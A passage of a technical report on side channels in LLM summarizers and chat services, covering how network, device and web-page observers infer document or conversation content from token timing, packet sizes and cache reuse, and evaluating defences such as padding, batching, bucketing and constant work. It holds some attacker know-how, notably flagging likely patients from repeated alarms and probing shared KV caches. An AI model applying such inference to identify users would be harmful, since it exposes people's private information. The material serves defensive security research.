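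Mixed documents cause a related problem. An insurance claim might contain a medical report, a contract and several emails. Its total length would not match any one of these types, and it may have no single correct label.

Researchers who study website fingerprinting have dealt with this issue for more than a decade. In website fingerprinting, an attacker tries to identify the websites that people visit through Tor, an anonymity network that passes encrypted traffic through several volunteers' computers. In a closed-world test, people visit only sites that the attacker is monitoring, while in an open-world test they can visit other sites too.

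Juarez, Afroz and colleagues showed in 2014 that users' browsing habits, location and browser version could greatly affect how well the attack worked. They also criticized earlier work for ignoring base rates. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, tested an attack on genuine Tor traffic. Accuracy was above 95% for five popular websites, but below 80% for 25 and below 60% for 100. They concluded that monitoring more than a small set of sites was probably infeasible.

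Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) dispute this conclusion in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, arguing that Cherubin and colleagues handicapped their attacker unnecessarily. That attacker trained on traffic leaving Tor, where it could see the website but not the particular page, and then had to recognize traffic entering Tor. Shadbeh and colleagues' attacker instead trained on its own visits to just over 100 pages, recorded where traffic enters the network.

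In a test against a background of real users' traffic, with ten unmonitored visits for every monitored one, the best classifier caught 92.2% of the monitored visits, and 95.6% of its alarms were correct. A well-trained attacker can therefore sometimes succeed in open conditions.

However, alarms are less reliable when visits to monitored pages are rare. If all the wrong alarms came from unmonitored pages, the false-alarm rate was about 0.42%. At that rate, if one visit in 1,000 were to a monitored page, only about 18% of alarms would be correct.

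Website traffic also contains far more detail than the timing of a summary. Each recording in this study had at least 200 fixed-size units of data, and the attacker could see the direction of each one. Shadbeh and colleagues found that classifiers that ignored timing coped much better with changes in network conditions, but an observer of a local summarizer may have only timing to use.

### When a weak signal is still useful

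An observer can choose to classify only some documents. In the example with averages of 90 and 110 tokens, the observer could guess "contract" only when a summary exceeds 150 tokens. About 5.5% of contract summaries and 0.8% of news summaries would be that long, so the guess would be right 87% of the time if the two types were equally common. The observer would miss most contracts, but that might be acceptable to someone looking for a few likely cases.

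Outside knowledge can also change the base rate. An alarm from the medical detector is right 15% of the time when 1% of documents are medical, but 95% of the time in a clinic where half of them are. The observer might learn the setting from the user's job, a calendar entry or the name of the app. In the clinic, however, guessing "medical" would be right half the time without any measurement.

Repeated observation can help more when the observer wants to learn about a person rather than a particular document. *Whisper Leak* notes that several suspicious conversations from the same user could give an attacker more confidence. Suppose one person in 100 is a patient whose documents are half medical, while only 1% of everyone else's are. Over 20 documents, the medical detector would raise an average of 9.5 alarms for a patient and 1.2 for anyone else.

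An observer who treats six or more alarms as evidence that someone is a patient would identify about 97% of patients and wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 other people. About 93% of the people flagged would be patients, even though a single alarm is usually false when medical reports are rare.

This calculation assumes that the false alarms are independent and equally likely for everyone. Someone who regularly summarizes insurance letters might trigger the detector much more often than average if those letters are about as long as medical reports. With a false-alarm rate of 30%, that person would average six alarms in 20 documents without summarizing any medical reports.

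## Token batching, random delay and fixed-time output as defences

Delaying a summarizer's output hides how long the summary took from someone who times the text as it appears, but not from a program that monitors the processor's load. If a laptop finishes a summary after 2 seconds and the app waits until 4 seconds to show it, the processor's load still drops after 2 seconds.

Token batching, random delay and fixed finishing times normally change only when the text appears, so in most cases they don't hide the length of a job from another program on the device. To hide it, the model has to do the same amount of work for every document, which takes extra time and battery power. Removing the other program's ability to observe the job often uses less of both.

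The earlier example with two document types can show how much each defence helps. News summaries averaged 90 tokens and contract summaries 110, both with a standard deviation of 25, and an observer who knew the exact length guessed the type correctly 65.5% of the time. If the model takes 20 milliseconds per token, summaries of average length take 1.8 and 2.2 seconds.

### Token batching

With token batching, the software collects k tokens and releases them together. If k is 10, a 90-token summary arrives in nine pieces, 200 milliseconds apart. This hides the interval before each token, which matters most when speculative decoding produces tokens in bursts.

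Batching also makes the token count less precise, but this does not always reduce the observer's accuracy. With groups of 20, the observer's best cutoff of 100 tokens falls on the boundary between the fifth and sixth groups, so counting groups works as well as counting tokens. With groups of 40, the nearest boundaries are at 80 and 120 tokens, and accuracy falls to 61%.

An observer can still time the whole summary when tokens appear in groups. The last group appears when the model finishes, so a 90-token summary ends after 1.8 seconds and a 110-token one after 2.2 seconds. Grouping also leaves the average speed visible. In the earlier speculative decoding example, a 90-token summary took 3.2 seconds for predictable text and 4.7 seconds for less predictable text, and grouping the tokens would not change either time.

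Wei and colleagues tested batching against their attack, which uses packet sizes to identify which of 50 known medical questions a user asked. They combined the output of up to 20 passes of the main model into one packet. The table shows the attack's lowest accuracy with batching, compared with 2% for guessing.

| Drafting method | Known questions, no batching | Known questions, 20 passes | Reworded questions, no batching | Reworded questions, 20 passes |
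|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADE | 65% | 9.2% | 14% | 5.2% |
| BiLD | 49.2% | 11.2% | 20% | 4% |
| REST | 100% | 52% | 40% | 17.6% |

Batching makes the display jerkier. If each pass took 91 milliseconds, as on a Pixel 9 Pro, the user would see new text only every 1.8 seconds. At 3.36 tokens per pass, a 90-token summary would arrive in just two pieces, which is almost the same as not streaming.

Wei and colleagues also suggest the opposite approach, spreading the tokens from each pass evenly over time, but they did not test it. The software would limit how many tokens it releases per pass and hold back the rest. This should hide the bursts without making the user wait for large blocks of text, but the display would fall behind whenever the drafter predicted many tokens correctly, losing some of the benefit of speculative decoding.

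### Padding and extra packets on the network

Only apps that send documents to a server need protection from a network observer, and nearly all measurements of these defences come from servers.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences in *Whisper Leak* against an attacker who uses packet sizes and times to identify conversations about money laundering. Random padding adds text of random length to each packet. Packet injection sends fake packets at random moments between the real ones. The scores are AUPRC.

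| Defence | Service | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tokens per packet | GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini, Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |

GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect. On most of the other models tested, batching five or more tokens removed most of the risk. The test simulated batching by regrouping recorded packets, and real batching is not always as effective. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus sent an estimated 4.4 tokens per packet, yet the attack on it scored 99.1%.

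When the target is rare, a drop of four or five points in an attack's score can greatly reduce its precision. In the original tests, the attack scored 93.4% against GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service and 98.6% on OpenAI's. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target, the projected precision for an attacker trying to catch a tenth of the targets was 2.3% on Microsoft's service and 100% on OpenAI's. McDonald and Bar Or think the risk that remains after random padding is probably too small for a practical attack with current techniques.

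The timing-only results are more relevant to token timing, but they show weaker protection. Packet injection lowered the timing-only score for Microsoft's GPT-4.1 nano from 83.6% to 75.9%, the largest drop among eight models. The score for Gemini 1.5 Flash fell only from 82.2% to 81.7%, and the score for Mistral Large rose slightly, from 64.4% to 64.6%. Injection also doubled or tripled the traffic.

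Wei and colleagues also found that padding every packet to 1,024 bytes made their attack no better than guessing, but it made the text portion of the packets 230 times as large. The original packets were tiny, so a 90-token summary sent in 27 packets would still take up about 28 kilobytes, less than a small photograph. Padding would not hide how many passes the model made or when each one finished.

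Random padding of up to 48 bytes added less data, bringing the total to five to eight times the original size. It reduced accuracy to near guessing for LADE and BiLD, but only to between 27% and 34% for REST on known questions.

None of these measures hides the size of the uploaded document. Padding every upload to 64 kilobytes would make the 150-word email and the 9,000-word contract the same size, and would add about a twentieth of a second at 10 megabits per second.

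### What the providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying the providers of all 28 models in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had addressed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. OpenAI and Microsoft added a field of random-length text to each streamed message, as Cloudflare had done after the token-length attack of 2024. Some providers declined to make changes, and others did not respond to repeated messages.

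A vendor's defence can be lost before the text reaches the user. *NETECHO* examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found comprehensive protection in only one, the chat websites that large vendors such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves. Many other chatbots receive text from a vendor's API and stream it to the user from their own server, which often sends the tokens one by one even if the vendor padded or grouped them.

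In the team's tests with GPT-4o, the classifier identified the right disease 73.0% of the time when the attacker watched the vendor's interface, which put about two tokens in each packet. Accuracy was 92.0% when the attacker watched a chatbot that re-streamed the same model's output. For contract clauses, the figures were 80.7% and 89.2%.

A developer whose app sends long documents to a server has to check the app's own stream. That may take some work, because popular web frameworks have no built-in support for padding, and a non-standard message format can break other software.

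### Random delay

Timing noise seems an obvious way to hide a small difference. In the example, suppose the interval before each token varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, as large as the interval itself.

1. Over about 100 tokens, independent variations partly cancel out. Their total has a standard deviation of 20 × √100 = 200 milliseconds, which is equivalent to 10 tokens.
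2. The summaries already vary by 25 tokens. Together, the two sources give √(25² + 10²) = 26.9 tokens.
3. The cutoff is then 10 / 26.9 = 0.37 standard deviations from each average, and the observer is right 64.5% of the time instead of 65.5%.

Even this result overstates the protection, because it assumes that the noise sometimes makes a token appear early, and software can only add delay. A random delay of between 0 and 69 milliseconds has the same standard deviation but averages 35 milliseconds. Adding it before every token lowers accuracy only to 65.4% and lengthens a 100-token summary from 2 seconds to 5.5. It also widens the gap between news and contracts, because the longer summary includes more delays.

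If the observer can see individual tokens appear, the noise has no effect on the count.

One large delay works better than many small ones. If the app waits for a random time of up to 4 seconds before showing the finished summary, the attack's accuracy drops to 55%, but the average wait doubles from 2 seconds to 4.

However, noise averages out over repeated observations. An observer who knew that ten independent summaries were all of the same type could average their times and identify that type correctly about 69% of the time, or about 94% of the time with 100 summaries.

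### Fixed finishing times

The app can release summaries only at certain times instead of adding noise, which researchers call bucketing. If there are m allowed finishing times, the finishing time of one summary can carry at most log₂(m) bits of information, which is zero bits for one allowed time, one bit for two, and two bits for four.

The table compares several rules for the example. The observer sees only when the complete summary appears.

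| Rule | Average time until the summary appears | Observer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.0 s | 65.5% |
| Random delay of 0 to 4 s | 4.0 s | 55% |
| Release at 2 s or 4 s | 3.0 s | 65.5% |
| Release at 3 s or 4 s | 3.0 s | 52% |
| Release at 4 s only | 4.0 s | 50% |

Releasing every summary at a fixed time of 4 seconds makes the user wait as long as the random delay does, and it hides the document type almost completely, however many summaries the observer sees.

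The two rules that use a pair of release times have the same one-bit limit and the same average wait, but one protects document type much better than the other. The observer's best cutoff between news and contracts is exactly 2 seconds, so releasing summaries at 2 or 4 seconds reveals which side of the cutoff each one falls on, which is all the observer needs. With release times of 3 and 4 seconds, about 97% of summaries appear at 3 seconds, so the release time reveals much less. The bit limit is therefore a poor guide to how well a rule protects a particular secret, and to choose good release times the developer has to know roughly how long each document type takes to summarize.

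At 20 milliseconds per token, a summary of more than 200 tokens would miss the last allowed output time of 4 seconds. Only about one contract summary in 6,000 would be that long, but a contract would be about 30 times as likely as a news article to produce one. The app would have to cut the summary short or accept that its lateness makes it stand out.

Fixed-time output adds much more delay when documents differ in length. On the Pixel 9 Pro, the short email took 3.1 seconds in total and the truncated contract took 16.0 seconds. A single release time of 16 seconds would make the email take five times as long. Release times of 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds would be easier to accept, because no job longer than 4 seconds would take more than twice its normal time. But the email would appear at 4 seconds and the contract at 16, so the observer could still tell them apart.

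### How leakage adds up over many observations

Köpf and Dürmuth (2009), in *A Provably Secure And Efficient Countermeasure Against Timing Attacks*, studied a similar defence for encryption. They proved that an attacker who does not know the messages can learn at most

|O| × log₂(n + 1) bits

about the key from n measurements, where |O| is the number of possible observations. With two allowed times and 100 measurements, the limit is about 13 bits instead of 100. The saving is possible because the key stays the same, so only the number of times each observation occurs is informative.

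This result does not apply directly to a summarizer, because every new document is a new secret. With two allowed finishing times, the timings of 100 unrelated documents could reveal up to 100 bits in total. The bound is more relevant when the same document or the same fact about a person affects all the measurements.

Bucketing can also fail against an attacker who chooses inputs in response to earlier timings. *Bucketing and information flow analysis for provable timing attack mitigation* shows that bucketing is not enough in general to ensure security, and gives conditions under which it is. An attacker who can only observe someone else's summarizer, without choosing its inputs, is weaker.

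### Predictive mitigation

A developer may not know in advance how long the model will take on each device. In *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) proposed wrapping a system in a component that delays the system's outputs so that their timing reveals only a limited amount of information. The component can meet any chosen limit, but this slows the output.

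Predictive mitigation predicts when each output will be ready. If the output is ready by the predicted time, the mitigator holds it until then, so its timing reveals nothing new. If the output is late, the mitigator switches to a slower schedule, for example by doubling the predicted interval. Only late outputs leak information, and they become rare as the intervals grow.

Suppose a summarizer starts with a prediction of 4 seconds. If an email takes 3.1 seconds to summarize, its summary appears after 4 seconds. If a contract then takes 31.7 seconds, it exceeds the predictions of 4, 8 and 16 seconds, and its summary appears after 32. From then on, every summary appears after 32 seconds, including those of short emails. The observer can tell that one document was long, but can learn nothing more from the timing unless a later job takes over 32 seconds.

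A half-minute wait for every email would be unacceptable to most users. Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, reduce such waits by making separate timing predictions for different types of request, provided the type is public. A summarizer could use one prediction for headlines and another for seven-bullet summaries, if the setting is not secret. A separate prediction for long documents would reveal their length.

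Making separate predictions for each type leaks more, because each type's predictions can be wrong independently. The proposed compromise allows each type a few mispredictions of its own, after which its predictions depend on the total number of mispredictions across all types.

In a test of this method on a web page that made 49 requests to its servers, treating all requests to the same server alike nearly tripled the loading time. Dividing them into seven types by server and file format added only about 30% to the loading time and leaked at most 850 bits over 100,000 requests. That averages less than a hundredth of a bit per request, but a single misprediction could reveal much more than that about one request.

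### Making outputs the same length

An app could also have the model write outputs of the same length. Zhang and colleagues, who inferred labels from the length of a model's explanations, changed the instruction "Provide an explanation" to ask for a 60-word explanation. They chose three tasks in which length revealed a lot about the label, and they gave the attacker exact token counts.

On GPT-4o, the attack's average success fell from 88.2% to 61.9%, where guessing gives 50%. On Gemma 2 9B, it rose slightly, from 79.3% to 80.3%. The instruction adds almost no computation, but developers have to test it on their own model. The prompts still contained examples with longer explanations for one label, and Gemma 2 may have followed those examples instead of the instruction.

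For translation, where the content dictates the length, the same researchers calculated how much longer replies would take if each were delayed to match the language with the most tokens. The increase was 93% on average for Tower, which needs about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages, and about 13% for the two models whose tokenizers treat languages more evenly. Hiding the number of bytes as well would require 67% to 108% more text.

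Padding adds the most delay when one document type has much longer summaries than the others. In the *UniSumEval* data, summaries of medical papers would take 20 seconds to generate on a Pixel, compared with about 12 for the average genre, so delaying every genre to the medical average would add about 67% to the average time. Individual medical summaries would often take longer than 20 seconds, and their timing would still identify them.

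### Constant work

With fixed-time output, the model has to keep computing until the fixed time, because a program that monitors the processor can detect when it stops. In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad and Guri considered this defence for images. If the model processed every image as five patches, a tall image would take as long as a square one, about 126% longer than it normally takes on their Intel desktop. For a user with equal numbers of tall and square images, the average processing time would rise by 39%.

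Their lower-overhead alternative is a "privacy mode" that shrinks every image to one fixed size, as older models did, but this might make the small print on a scanned contract unreadable.

For text, constant-work padding would mean filling every input to the limit and always generating the same number of output tokens. At Pixel 9 Pro speeds, with 4,000 input tokens and 90 output tokens, every job would take 16 seconds. The short email would take about five times its normal processing time. The software would also have to turn off speculative decoding, because filler would probably be easier or harder to predict than a real summary.

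This is the only defence here that hides a job's length from an app measuring contention or battery use. Its overhead is hard to justify for notification summaries, which are all short anyway, but might be acceptable for a law firm that summarizes a few dozen documents a day on mains power.

### Delaying the stream at a server's gateway

A server can sometimes delay a reply without wasting computing power. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) uses such delays to protect the key-value cache that some servers share between customers. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server reuses its earlier work and the second reply starts sooner. An attacker can therefore send guesses at how another customer's prompt continues and look for a fast reply.

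Mirage works in four steps:

1. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after the same sensitive opening. Ordinary users try few, while an attacker has to try many.
2. It lets the first continuation through at full speed.
3. When a second one follows quickly, it delays the first output token to match a slow reply for a prompt that is not in the cache. The target is above about 97% of such replies.
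4. It delays every later token by the same amount. If it held back only the first token, the others would pile up behind it and arrive in a telltale burst.

The delay happens at the gateway, which passes the text to the user, while the GPU processes other requests. On Llama 3 8B, the first token took 150 milliseconds for an ordinary first request and 418 milliseconds during an attack. Delaying every sensitive request would have made ordinary users wait 417 milliseconds as well. The most successful attack recovered the first token of a hidden name 92.4% of the time without a defence and 0.2% of the time with Mirage.

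A phone gains much less from this design. It usually has no other customers' requests to process during the delay, so the processor goes idle and another app can detect that the job has finished. Mirage also recognizes attackers by the requests they send, and an app that only measures contention sends none. Yan and Zhang explicitly exclude leaks through token counts and hardware from their system's scope.

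A malicious web page that repeatedly queries a shared browser model is a closer match, because the browser can monitor its requests. But such a page would send exact repeats, which Mirage ignores, so a browser would need a different rule to detect the page.

### Removing the observer's view

Several measures restrict what an observer can measure, and most of them cost little.

Non-streaming output shows the summary only when it is complete. This leaves only the total time visible, but that was all Zhang and colleagues' timing attack needed. For the truncated contract on a Pixel, the user would wait 16 seconds for the first word instead of about 8, though the full summary would be ready no later.

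**Coarser logs.** A developer who wants to know why a summarizer is slow can log its speed instead of exact token counts and durations. The laptop entry in the earlier example would become 400 input and 20 output tokens per second. If the developer needs lengths, logging a broad range is safer than logging the exact count. In the example with 1,000 other documents, the range from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens would match about 680 of them, so an employer could no longer use the log to confirm a guess about a particular agreement. The range would still distinguish a long contract from an email. The log must also leave out durations, because they would reveal the token counts.

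Hadad and Guri recommend blocking ordinary programs from the processor's performance counters. This stops their attack on image content but not the one on image shape. They also suggest adding random memory activity while the model runs, which would somewhat reduce speed and battery life. This activity would have to vary between runs, because the steady activity in their load test did not hide the difference between images.

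If each web page had its own copy of the model, pages would no longer share a queue that one of them could time. This would multiply the memory required, though, and two copies running at once would still slow each other down. A browser could instead refuse requests from background pages. That would stop a hidden tab from probing the model, but it would also prevent a page from finishing a long summary after the user switches tabs. The browser could also keep the queue closed until a fixed time after each job starts, so that a waiting page would measure the fixed time even though the model had already finished.

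### Matching the defence to the observer

| Observer | What helps | What does little |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the network, when the app uses a server | Padded uploads and packets, large batches, fixed finishing times | Restricting counters on the device |
| Another app that measures contention or battery use | Constant work, limits on background apps | Batching or delaying the output |
| A web page that shares the model | Blocking background requests, a queue with fixed times | Batching, non-streaming output |
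| Someone who reads performance logs | Speeds or broad ranges instead of counts and durations | Any delay to the output |
| A program that reads cache-miss counters | Restricted counters | Fixed finishing times |

A developer of a local summarizer can start by changing the logs, since this does not slow the user down and an exact count in them is the most precise signal most outsiders could get. Protection against other apps is mainly up to the operating system, which can limit what they measure and how much they run in the background. The summarizer's only defence against them is to do a constant amount of work, and it has to do the extra work for every document, even when no other app is measuring it.
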